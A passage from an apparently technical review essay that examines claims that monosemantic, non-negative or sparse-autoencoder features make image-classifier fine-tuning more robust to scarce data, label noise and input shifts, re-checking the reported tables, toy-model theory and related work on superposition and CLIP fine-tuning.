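| 50% | 89.7 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| 100% | 90.5 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

The non-negative loss gave lower training accuracy and higher validation accuracy at every training-set size. With 10% of the data, it lowered training accuracy by 4.9 points and raised validation accuracy by 3.7, so the gap between the two shrank from 39.3 points to 30.7. (The paper's text gives the validation gain as 3.9 points, which may be left over from an earlier version that has the same number.) The validation gain fell to 2.0 points with 20% of the data, 1.7 with half and 0.5 with all of it.

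With non-negative features, the network fitted the training images less closely and did better on new ones, as expected from a regularizer. If these features had simply made the task easier, training accuracy would have risen or held steady.

Slower learning could produce the same pattern. A tenth of the data over the same 100 epochs means a tenth as many training steps, and the ReLU blocks part of the gradient in each. The non-negative network might just have made less progress, as if training had stopped early. A result from Wang and colleagues counts against this explanation. When they trained networks from scratch on all of ImageNet-100, those with the non-negative loss learned about twice as fast as those with the ordinary one during the first 40 epochs. But a pretrained network that suddenly loses its negative values may behave differently, especially with less data.

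Going from 10% to 20% of the data raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 11.6 points. If accuracy grows about evenly with each doubling, the 3.7-point gain is equivalent to roughly 25% more labelled images, which would be useful where labels are expensive. The setting is only loosely "few-shot", however. The term usually refers to a handful of images per class, but ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, so the smallest sample still had about 130. The network had also seen all the training images, without labels, during pretraining.

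Other choices in fine-tuning seem to matter as much as the ReLU. With all the labels and ordinary cross-entropy, Wang and colleagues reached 78.6% after 50 epochs and, in another experiment, 77.3% after 30. The ordinary baseline of Zhang and colleagues reached only 75.6% after 100 epochs, slightly less than the 76.1% that Wang and colleagues got from a network with no pretraining. The 3-point difference between 78.6% and 75.6% is six times the gain from the non-negative loss on the full data. The set-ups may differ in unreported ways, but a baseline this low suggests that its settings were not the best ones.

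Wang and colleagues also compared the loss with a simple architectural change, keeping a two-layer projector between the ResNet and the classifier. Validation accuracy on ImageNet-100 with clean labels was as follows.

| Loss | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| Non-negative | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Ordinary, with projector | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| Non-negative, with projector | 79.2 | 82.0 |

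In fine-tuning, the non-negative loss added 1.6 points and the projector added 2.5. With the projector in place, the non-negative loss added only 0.9. The gains from the two changes partly overlap, so a fair test of the ReLU has to hold the projector fixed.

### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the whole training set with symmetric label noise. Their figure has ten points for each loss, which is consistent with noise rates from 0 to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The last column below adds the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen ordinary features, as reported in the earlier version of the paper.

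| Noise rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | Non-negative fine-tuning | Gain | Frozen ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.6 | 76.1 | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 73.3 | 73.4 | 0.1 | 63.1 |
| 20% | 68.3 | 70.8 | 2.5 | 61.8 |
| 30% | 64.5 | 69.6 | 5.1 | 60.1 |
| 40% | 62.0 | 67.3 | 5.3 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 59.7 | 64.0 | 4.3 | 56.4 |
| 60% | 52.7 | 57.6 | 4.9 | 54.9 |
| 70% | 49.4 | 54.3 | 4.9 | 53.1 |
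| 80% | 32.7 | 46.2 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| 90% | 15.3 | 28.3 | 13.0 | 34.4 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the gains keep growing with the noise rate, up to 11.9 points. But in their figure, the largest gain is 13.5 points, and the gain stays at about 5 points between 30% and 70% noise before jumping at 80%.

The jump looks less impressive next to the last column, where the network was frozen and only a classifier was trained. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this at 60% noise and above. Non-negative fine-tuning also did worse at 80% and 90% noise, by 2.7 and 6.1 points. Someone who suspected that most of the labels were wrong would therefore do better to keep the network frozen. The frozen features probably came from the projector, so a classifier trained on the ResNet's own output may do even better than the one in the table.

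The results at moderate noise are more useful. At 20% to 50% noise, fine-tuning clearly beats freezing, and the non-negative loss improves fine-tuning by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Real datasets are also more likely to have error rates in the lower part of this range than near 90%, although their errors are seldom spread evenly over all classes.

The constraint may help with wrong labels themselves, or only with the loss of information they cause. By the estimate in the previous section, a set of labels with 30% noise carries about as much information as a clean set 49% of its size. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.2% with half of the data and clean labels, but only 64.5% with 30% noise, which is 7.7 points lower than the lost information would explain. With the non-negative loss, this gap was 4.3 points (73.9% against 69.6%), which suggests that the constraint does limit the fitting of wrong labels.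 However, the estimate is rough because it comes from a much simpler classifier. It also predicts that 70% noise should be about as bad as having 9% of the data, and at that noise level ordinary fine-tuning showed no such gap, scoring 49.4% against 49.2% with a clean 10% of the data.

Training accuracy would show more directly whether the constraint regularizes, because if it does, the network should reproduce a smaller share of the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues report training accuracies for the small samples but not for the noisy labels, so the evidence for regularization is less complete there.

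### Semantic consistency after fine-tuning

The fine-tuned networks differ much more in semantic consistency than in accuracy. After fine-tuning on 20% of the data, Zhang and colleagues measured semantic consistency of 2.1% with the ordinary loss and 18.4% with the non-negative one. With 20% of the labels wrong, the figures were 3.4% and 20.6%. The non-negative loss raised validation accuracy by 2.0 points in the first condition and 2.5 points in the second.

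Sparsity raises this measure even for meaningless features, but only extreme sparsity would explain scores near 20%. In a set of 5,000 images spread evenly over 100 classes, a meaningless feature would score about 18% only if it were active on six or seven images. Some features that are active this rarely could still inflate the average. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many features are zero after image fine-tuning, which would help determine whether sparsity explains the scores.

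We should also expect some increase because the measure uses the same classes as the training. Fine-tuning teaches the network to separate 100 classes, and the measure counts a feature as consistent if it responds to only one of them. The ordinary network learns the same classes, but the measure does not detect this if the network's features stay dense. So the figures show that the non-negative loss produces features that are inactive on most classes. They do not show that the features correspond to concepts finer or more general than the labels, or that the change in meaning caused the gain in accuracy. With only two conditions and no scores for individual networks, we cannot tell whether networks with more consistent features overfit less.

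### The starting network and the place of the ReLU

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as maintaining monosemanticity during fine-tuning, which would require a starting network that already has monosemantic features. But they write that they fine-tune "contrastive pretrained models" with both losses, and Wang and colleagues, who devised the non-negative loss, started from a standard SimCLR network. The features of such a network scored 1.0%, the lowest possible value. If fine-tuning with both losses started from such a network, there was no monosemanticity to maintain, and the non-negative loss made dense features sparse.

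The non-negative runs may instead have started from a network with non-negative pretraining, since the instructions published with the code list separate fine-tuning configurations for the ordinary, non-negative and SAE models, each with its own pretrained network as input. In that case, part of the gain could come from the pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that a non-negatively pretrained network reached 79.2% after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet-100, while an ordinary one reached 77.3%. That 1.9-point difference is larger than the 0.5 points that Zhang and colleagues report for the full dataset.

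It is also unclear which layer's output passes through the ReLU. A standard ResNet already ends by applying a ReLU and then averaging the values across the image. Those averages can't be negative, so a second ReLU after the averaging would change nothing. The two losses would then be identical, and any difference in accuracy would have to come from something else.

Zhang and colleagues again place the classifier after the "backbone". If that means the ResNet alone, their formula has no effect. But training accuracy differed by up to 4.9 points, so the runs must have differed in some other way. They may have kept the projector, whose last layer can produce negative values, or removed the ResNet's final ReLU. They may also have constrained the class weights, as in the original definition, or used different starting networks.

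The semantic consistency scores suggest that the features did not come from a projector without a ReLU. If they had, almost none of them would be exactly zero, and the ordinary network should score about 1%, as it did before fine-tuning. It scored 2.1% and 3.4%, so some of its features must have been inactive on many images. The pooled output of a ResNet contains such zeros, because a feature that is absent from every part of the image averages to zero, but the extra ReLU would have no effect on that output.

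The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' comparison of the two losses without a projector. If they used a standard ResNet, the ReLU on the features did nothing, and the gains of 1.6 and 2.5 points came from the non-negative class weights. They state that they applied the ReLU to the classifier when training from scratch. Their results with the projector, where the gains were 0.9 and 0.8 points, avoid the problem with the features.

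A clean experiment would fine-tune the same starting network with each loss, keep the architecture the same, and place the ReLU where it has negative values to remove. Until someone runs it, the fine-tuning results are stronger evidence that the training recipe as a whole works than that it works because of non-negative features.

### Top-K activations and a direct penalty on mixed features

Some independent evidence that sparse activations reduce sensitivity to wrong labels predates the work on monosemantic fine-tuning. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, and found that ordinary training makes the hidden layers of their feed-forward blocks sparse. On average, only 3.0% of the values were non-zero in the language model T5-Base and 6.3% in the image model ViT-B16. When they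 made the layers even sparser by keeping only the K largest values for each input, the resulting models were less sensitive to noisy training data, more robust to corrupted inputs and better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

This supports the benefit of sparsity but provides little evidence about single meanings, because Li and colleagues limited the number of active values inside the network without trying to align them with concepts. They also found that sparsity emerges when the training labels are random. A network can evidently become sparse while learning labels unrelated to the images, so sparsity alone doesn't show that the network has avoided overfitting.

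The opposite approach is to reward single meanings directly. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, turn the image-similarity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* into a penalty for fine-tuning. For feature k, the score is

MS_k = Σ ã_kn ã_km s_nm / Σ ã_kn ã_km

where both sums run over all pairs of images n and m. Here ã_kn is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_nm is the similarity of the two images according to the separate image model. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times (1 − the average score).

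Comparing all pairs would be slow, but the sums can be rewritten so that one pass over the images is enough. The sum of ã_kn ã_km over all pairs equals the square of the total activation minus the total of the squared activations, divided by two. A similar identity holds for the numerator. The penalty added only 0.4% to the time per epoch when fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied the penalty to the network's own last layer, the model overfit, keeping the score high by fitting a fixed subset of the images. They suspect this layer was unsuited to the penalty because it had not originally been trained to produce monosemantic features. Adding a linear layer before the classifier and penalizing that layer's output solved the problem. One feature, for example, was active on 2,837 images without the penalty but only 73 with it, and those 73 looked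 alike.

The gains in accuracy were small. The best of four penalty strengths raised a ResNet-50 from 80.34% to 80.93% on ImageNet and from 88.05% to 88.29% on CIFAR-100. A CLIP model improved from 78.45% to 78.52% on ImageNet and from 88.04% to 88.47% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the three weaker penalties left the ResNet-50 slightly below its baseline. All of these experiments used full training sets with their original labels, where Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report no tests with small samples or added label noise, where a regularizer would have more overfitting to prevent. Their initial failure does show that a network can learn features that are single-meaning on its training images by overfitting to those images.

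## Explanations for the gain, tested on a two-concept model

Zhang and colleagues attribute their gains to how monosemantic features separate the classes, which they believe makes a classifier less likely to fit noise. They support this with an observation on real images, a simulation and a small theory, all mainly about wrong labels.

### The features behind correct answers

Zhang and colleagues made this observation using a linear classifier that they trained on frozen ImageNet-100 features with 90% label noise. For each class, they took the feature with the largest weight and looked at the images that activated it most. These images were all boathouses for the boathouse class, which had the highest accuracy, but came from several classes for jeans, which had the lowest.

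They then took the most active feature of each image and computed its semantic consistency. On ImageNet-100, the average was 22.5% for correctly classified images and 16.3% for misclassified ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 14.9% and 9.4%.

This correlation could arise simply because some classes are easier than others. Boathouses look much alike, so pretraining can easily give them a feature of their own, and almost any classifier can recognize them. Jeans are harder on both counts because they appear on all sorts of people in all sorts of places. The measure also uses the class labels, which makes the result nearly circular. If a feature is active mainly on boathouses, an image that activates it strongly is probably a boathouse, and the classifier will probably get it right.

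The test also compares images within one set of features. Ordinary contrastive features have an average semantic consistency of 1.0%, so scores between 9% and 22% almost certainly come from one of the sparse models. Comparing those scores can't show why that model beats the ordinary one. A better test would compare images of the same class, or remove single features and check whether accuracy falls more when the removed feature is monosemantic.

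### A simulation with 40 concepts

The simulation uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues (2022). Each input x is a list of 40 numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The label is the concept with the largest number, so there are 40 classes. The encoder computes h = WᵀWx, where W has 20 rows and 40 columns, so the 40 concepts must pass through 20 dimensions.

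In the monosemantic version, WᵀW is diagonal with 20 non-zero entries, so it keeps 20 concepts and drops the rest. In the polysemantic version, superposition lets more than 20 concepts share the 20 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each kind of feature and measured its accuracy.

| Features | Clean | 90% label noise in training | Gaussian noise on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
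| Monosemantic | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Polysemantic | 58% | 26% | 16% |

The polysemantic features win on clean data and lose under both kinds of noise, a clearer reversal than the one in the image experiments.

Accuracy is 50% without label noise because the strongest concept is among the 20 kept ones half the time, and in those cases a classifier that picks the largest kept value is always right. Label noise should not lower this limit. With 40 classes and 90% noise, the true label is still 4.3 times as common as any other, so a classifier with enough examples should find roughly the same rule. The fall from 50% to 31% therefore suggests too few examples or too little training. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of training examples. If the polysemantic features did better again with ten times as many examples, the reversal would be an effect of sample size.

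The concepts are also unusually common for a study of superposition. Sharing dimensions works well when concepts seldom occur together, but here an average input contains 32 of the 40. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained a similar model with 100 concepts and 20 dimensions, and superposition appeared only once each concept was absent from more than about 40% of inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained with concepts absent from only 20% of inputs and do not explain how this produced both kinds of features. Their simulation may exaggerate the harm from superposition, because concepts that share dimensions collide on almost every input.

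### The two-concept theory

The theory reduces the model to two concepts and one dimension. As in the earlier example, x₁ stands for fur and x₂ for metal. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ exceeds x₂ and 0 if not. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic feature is x₁ − x₂.

To compare them, Zhang and colleagues use the criterion

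J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the feature's averages in the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within them. A large J is supposed to mean that the classes are easy to separate. The idea comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that looks for features with distant class averages and little spread within each class.

The averages follow from the definitions. If x₁ has some value t above zero, the label is 0 when x₂ is at least t, which has probability 0.8(1 − t). Weighting each value of t by this probability gives an average x₁ of 0.205 in class 0. The other averages are calculated in the same way.

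| | x₁ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average in class 0 | 0.205 | −0.359 |
| Average in class 1 | 0.611 | 0.389 |
| Δμ | 0.406 | 0.748 |
| σ₀ | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| σ₁ | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| J | 6.20 | 10.16 |

With clean labels the polysemantic feature scores higher, as it should, since the label depends on both concepts.

If each label flips with probability η, each noisy class becomes a mixture of the two true classes, so the averages move closer together. At 25% noise, Δμ falls to 0.499 of its clean value for both features. The spread within each noisy class grows because the class now contains members of the other, and it grows more for x₁ − x₂ because its true class averages are further apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that J falls by a larger fraction for x₁ − x₂ than for x₁ at any noise rate below 50%, and that x₁ has the higher J from 25% noise upwards.

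They prove a similar result for noisy inputs. Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ on both concepts leaves Δμ unchanged, but it adds λ² to the variance of x₁ and 2λ² to that of x₁ − x₂. The order of J then reverses at λ = 0.55. (The comment after the theorem gives 0.25, apparently by mistake.)

The October 2024 preprint by Zhang and colleagues and the version published at ICLR contain the same theorems and values of J. Both also contain a slip in the formula for the noisy variances, which has 1 + S² where the preceding lemma has 1 − S² (S is the probability of a zero). With the correct term, J at 25% noise is 2.103 for x₁ and 2.092 for x₁ − x₂, so the order does reverse, but only slightly.

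The published version limits the conclusion to "the toy model settings" and adds two results. The first extends the theory to features of the form w₁x₁ − w₂x₂. The second shows that, in an ideal case with correct labels, non-negative fine-tuning can produce one feature per class, with feature k proportional to the probability that the image belongs to class k. With 100 classes and 90% label noise, an image would be given its true label with probability 0.1 and each other label with probability about 0.009. Under the same formula, every feature would be active on every image, so the result can't explain why non-negative fine-tuning would help with noisy labels.

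### Testing the reversal at 25% noise

Zhang and colleagues did not make the calculations that follow, which use only their definitions and corrected formulas.

The criterion J depends on a feature's scale. If we double every value of the feature, Δμ doubles and σ₀σ₁ quadruples, so J halves. But a classifier can keep the same accuracy by halving its weight on that feature. Scale matters here because x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₁ − x₂ from −1 to 1. If we halve x₁ − x₂ to give it a range of the same width, its J at 25% noise becomes 4.18, about twice that of x₁, and remains higher at every noise rate below 50%.

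The usual criterion in discriminant analysis is the Fisher ratio, (Δμ)²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), which does not depend on the units.

| Noise rate | J, x₁ | J, x₁ − x₂ | Fisher ratio, x₁ | Fisher ratio, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.20 | 10.16 | 1.25 | 3.80 |
| 25% | 2.103 | 2.092 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 45% | 0.381 | 0.352 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

By this measure, the polysemantic feature stays ahead at every level of label noise, though its lead shrinks from a factor of 3.0 with clean labels to 1.8 at 25% noise and 1.7 close to 50%. It also stays ahead when the inputs are noisy, because the noise adds twice as much variance to x₁ − x₂ as to the monosemantic feature, but the squared distance between its class averages is 3.4 times as large.

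The first part of the theorem still holds. At 25% noise, the polysemantic feature x₁ − x₂ keeps 10% of its clean Fisher ratio, while x₁ keeps 17%, so the polysemantic feature loses relatively more. But its clean ratio is so much higher that it still separates the classes better than x₁ does.

Accuracy leads to the same conclusion. The sign of x₁ − x₂ gives every true label. With x₁ alone, the probability of label 1 is 0.2 + 0.8x₁ when x₁ is above zero, and it passes one half at x₁ = 0.375. A threshold there gets 77% of the labels right, the most that any rule based on x₁ alone can achieve. Label noise below 50% moves all these probabilities towards one half but never across it, so the best thresholds don't change. At 25% noise, even a crude classifier that puts its threshold halfway between the averages of the two noisy classes reaches 99.7% with x₁ − x₂ and 77% with x₁.

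The reversal also fails for some polysemantic features when we keep J and the original units. At 25% noise, the feature x₁ − ½x₂ has a J of 2.56, compared with 2.10 for x₁, and its J remains higher at all noise rates below 50%. The general theorem in the published version therefore covers only the larger relative loss.

Which feature does better in this model depends on the task. When the label depends on both concepts, x₁ alone lacks information that the classifier needs. If the label depended only on x₁, x₂ would interfere and the monosemantic feature would do better, but it would do so with both clean and noisy labels. The theory therefore doesn't explain why polysemantic features would do better with clean labels and worse with noisy ones.

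### Fitting wrong labels with limited data

The theory uses exact averages, as if the training set were infinite, so it leaves out overfitting. A rival explanation is that when training examples are limited, having fewer active features gives the classifier fewer ways to fit the wrong labels.

The simplest version is a standard result about least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error. With p features, n examples and random label errors of variance σ², the errors add about

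σ²p / n

to the average squared error of the model's predictions. The errors in n labels can point in n independent directions. A model with p weights can follow p of them, so it reproduces about p/n of the noise.

In the sparse case, where only s of the p features matter and training has to find them, the added error is on the order of σ²s log(p)/n, provided the features are not too strongly correlated. With 2,048 features of which 50 matter, s log(p) is about 380, so noise would add roughly a fifth as much error as in the dense case, ignoring constant factors.

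This second result is about sparse weights, however, and sparse activations alone don't give the same benefit. Suppose each image activates exactly one of p features, and all features are active equally often. Each feature's weight is then an average over n/p labels, and its variance is σ²p/n, the same as for dense features. Each wrong label affects fewer predictions, but each weight is averaged over fewer labels. The SAE in the image experiments has 256 active latents per image but 2,048 in all, each with its own weights. Sparsity reduces overfitting only if it lowers the number of features that contribute much to the fit over the whole training set. That may well happen with non-negative features, since the most active quarter of them held nearly everything the classifier needed.

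*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) makes a similar argument for ordinary contrastive features. It uses singular values, which measure how strongly a set of feature vectors extends in each of its main directions. The paper assumes that the images fall into K̄ sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within the class of fruit, and that altered copies of images resemble one another within a sub-class but not across sub-classes. From these assumptions, it proves that contrastive learning gives the features K̄ strong directions, which line up well with the true classes, while the rest are weak.

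They then consider a linear classifier with a penalty of strength β on squared weights. Label noise adds an error of at most

σ² (K̄ / n) / (1 + β)²

plus a term that is small if the sub-classes are distinct. The number of features p has given way to the number of sub-classes. If each class of CIFAR-100 were a single sub-class, K̄/n would be 100/50,000, or 0.2%, against 4.1% for 2,048 features. For perfectly compact sub-classes of equal size, Xue and colleagues also prove that the classifier recovers every true training label as long as symmetric noise leaves the true label the most common one. Both results are about the true labels of the training images, but in their experiments this accuracy was closely related to accuracy on new images.

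The argument doesn't depend on monosemanticity, because rotating the feature space mixes the meanings of its coordinates but leaves the singular values unchanged. A linear classifier with a penalty on squared weights makes the same predictions whether it is trained on the original or the rotated features. Aligning coordinates with concepts therefore can't by itself protect such a classifier from wrong labels. The method must also do something that a rotation can't, such as weakening some directions or discarding small activations, as the SAE does.

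Ordinary contrastive features do help in practice. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) found that starting training from these features significantly improved several methods for learning with noisy labels. At high noise rates, even plain cross-entropy training that started from them outperformed the best previous semi-supervised method by more than 50%.

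Xue and colleagues extend their account to fine-tuning the whole network. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear model whose features measure how sensitive its outputs are to each weight. On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, contrastive pretraining greatly reduced the smaller singular values of the matrix of these sensitivities, and the network took much longer to fit the wrong labels than one with random initial weights. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, fine-tuning after contrastive pretraining reached 36.7% accuracy, against 23.4% for the best method without pretraining.

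### The number of active features and the choice of layer

The published version of *Beyond Interpretability* adds two experiments that bear on this explanation. In the first, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active SAE latents and trained the same linear classifier on ImageNet-100. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

| Active latents | No label noise | 30% noise | 60% noise | 90% noise |
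|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| 128 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| Without the SAE | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

Using fewer active latents lowers accuracy with clean labels and raises it at 90% label noise, although the benefit stops growing at 256 latents. Strengthening a regularizer usually has the same effect. Limiting what the classifier can fit therefore explains this pattern as well as giving each feature a single meaning does. To separate the two explanations, we would need the semantic consistency at each setting, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

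The second experiment compares layers and confirms that the label-noise results used the projector's output. Discarding the projector helps with clean labels but not with noisy ones. With 90% noise, a classifier on the ordinary ResNet's own output reached 9.7% accuracy, against 34.4% on the projector's output. Non-negative pretraining raised accuracy at the ResNet's output only to 9.8% at that noise level.

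Zhang and colleagues point out that features before the projector are not guaranteed to be monosemantic. But the ordinary projector features have the lowest possible semantic consistency and still beat the ResNet's output by 24.7 points, nearly twice the gain from making the projector's output non-negative. Evidently something other than single meaning can protect strongly against wrong labels.

The number of features can't explain the difference, since a standard ResNet-18 has 512 outputs and the projector has 2,048. The theory of Xue and colleagues fits better. It predicts that the projector's output should have a few strong directions, because the contrastive loss acts on it directly. The ResNet's output may keep more of the detail that a classifier can use to fit wrong labels. Measuring the singular values of both outputs would test this. The outputs may also differ in scale, which would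 affect how closely a classifier fits the labels in 50 epochs.

### Superposition and altered inputs

The case that shared dimensions cause fragility is stronger for altered inputs than for wrong labels. *Adversarial examples* are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network fail. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps slightly with those of many others, by ε₁, ε₂ and so on. An attacker who raises the other features by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on shifts the first feature by Σδᵢεᵢ. Each term is tiny, but the attacker can choose the changes so that the terms add up instead of cancelling.

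Gorton and Lewis tested this in their toy model by training 30 networks on data with different levels of sparsity. The networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. Training on attacked inputs as well as clean ones reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about half that of ordinary networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also reports that superposition is sufficient to create this vulnerability in synthetic settings.

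One striking exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks stored concepts in antipodal pairs, with two concepts at opposite ends of the same dimension. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement, x₁ − x₂, to represent polysemantic features. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount of superposition.

For real networks, they could test only the reverse direction, whether robustness affects superposition, because no one knows how to change superposition directly. They took ResNet-18 models other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. At equal sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more resistant models better, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it. In the last stage of the network, strong attacks also raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351. These experiments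 concern inputs an attacker has chosen to do the most harm, whereas the image tests used random noise and unfamiliar styles. Neither involves errors in the training labels.

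## Limiting fine-tuning to the features the pretrained model already uses

SAE-FT leaves the pretrained features in place and penalizes fine-tuning for adding new ones, unlike the non-negative loss. Morelli and colleagues developed it for CLIP after measuring how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors in the same space. It can classify images without fine-tuning. The text encoder converts a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a pier", into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the image encoder and a linear classifier on labelled images with cross-entropy. On the full ImageNet, this raises the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a common version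 of CLIP, from 68.3% to 81.3%. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, accuracy falls from 77.7% to 71.3%.

Morelli and colleagues compared the image vectors of the two models in three ways. The first is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models agree on which images are alike. For each pair of images i and j, let K_ij be the dot product of their vectors in the pretrained model and L_ij the dot product in the fine-tuned one, after subtracting each model's average vector. Then

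CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional, and it falls towards 0 as they lose their resemblance. After ordinary fine-tuning it was 0.40.

The second measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the SAE's squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the vectors:

FVU = Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² / Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖²

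Here x̄ is the average vector, so predicting the average for every image would give an FVU of 1. Morelli and colleagues trained an SAE on the pretrained model's vectors and then applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. The FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28, so the SAE reconstructed the fine-tuned model's vectors worse than their average would.

The third measure, feature overlap, was 19%. It is the average share of an image's active SAE features that are active in both models. The SAE activates 16 of its 2,048 features for each image, so about three of the 16 were active in both. (The definition could also mean the share of all features active in either model, in which case about five were.) Two random sets of 16 features would overlap by less than 1% on average.

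Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts is stronger than the evidence supports. If fine-tuning merely rotated all the vectors together, no information would be lost and CKA would stay at 1, but a fixed SAE would detect few of its features because their directions would have changed. A CKA of 0.40 rules out a pure rotation, but rotation may still account for part of the missing overlap. And with an FVU of 1.28, the features that the SAE detects in the fine-tuned model may no longer mean what they meant before. A better test would be to train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model and match its features with the old ones.

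Other results suggest that many concepts survive fine-tuning. An image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet can still classify other datasets by comparing its vectors with CLIP's original text vectors. Its average accuracy on four of these datasets was 83.1%, down from 86.7% before fine-tuning. Its vectors must therefore still contain most of the information about those classes, in roughly the original directions.

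### Adaptation that reuses existing concepts

Lighter forms of fine-tuning seem to leave CLIP's features largely as they were. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied MaPLe in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. MaPLe freezes all of CLIP's weights and trains only a few extra input vectors for the two encoders, using a few labelled images per class. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the second-to-last layer of the image encoder and applied it to the model before and after adaptation. For each class, they compared the most common features before and after, and counted how many stayed common, became rare or went from rare to common.

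The researchers adapted the model on half of the classes in each dataset and tested it separately on the other half. The table shows four of the eleven datasets, with feature counts averaged over the training classes and accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Features kept | Lost | Gained | Accuracy, training classes | Accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 → 88.1 | 69.3 → 68.4 |
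| Cars | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 53.5 → 56.2 | 66.5 → 60.6 |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 → 75.2 | 53.4 → 55.6 |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 → 73.1 | 62.4 → 55.8 |

On the flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the common features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. When they kept only the most common features of each class, the adapted model classified images better than the original did with the same number of features. Satellite images, which differ most from CLIP's usual pictures, were the main exception.

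These results differ from the 19% overlap for several reasons. MaPLe can't change any weights and sees only a few images per class, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole image encoder over ten passes through ImageNet. Lim and colleagues also looked at an earlier layer and at the most common features of each class, and these class totals can hide changes in individual images. They left full fine-tuning for future work.

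On the cars, almost no common features changed, yet accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the classes left out of training and rose by only 2.7 points on the training classes. A model can evidently overfit through the links between features and classes while its features stay the same, so methods that aim to prevent overfitting by preserving features may not succeed.

Fine-tuning also seems to change a language model's features little. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs largely carried over from a language model to its fine-tuned version. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to process images, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues selected about 5% of the SAE features as both active on images and strongly rotated. That share depends on their thresholds and could not have exceeded 25%, because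 they counted only the quarter of features that had rotated most.

### The SAE-FT penalty

SAE-FT is meant to give full fine-tuning the same property, so that the model adapts by changing the strength of features it already uses. It starts with an SAE trained without labels on the pretrained model's image vectors, then keeps that SAE frozen.

During fine-tuning, each training image passes through the model being trained and through a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This gives two vectors, rᶠᵗ and r⁰, with SAE features sᶠᵗ and s⁰. Let Δr = rᶠᵗ − r⁰ and Δs = sᶠᵗ − s⁰. The first penalty, called the residual penalty, is

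L_resid = ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖²

It is zero if the change in features fully accounts for the change in the vector. The second penalty applies to new features:

L_new = (1/p) Σ_k (1 − m_k) |s_kᶠᵗ|

where p is the size of the dictionary, and m_k is 1 if feature k was active in the pretrained model for the same image and 0 if it was not. Features that were already active can grow or shrink without adding to this sum. The total loss is

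L = L_CE + λ (λ_resid L_resid + λ_add L_new)

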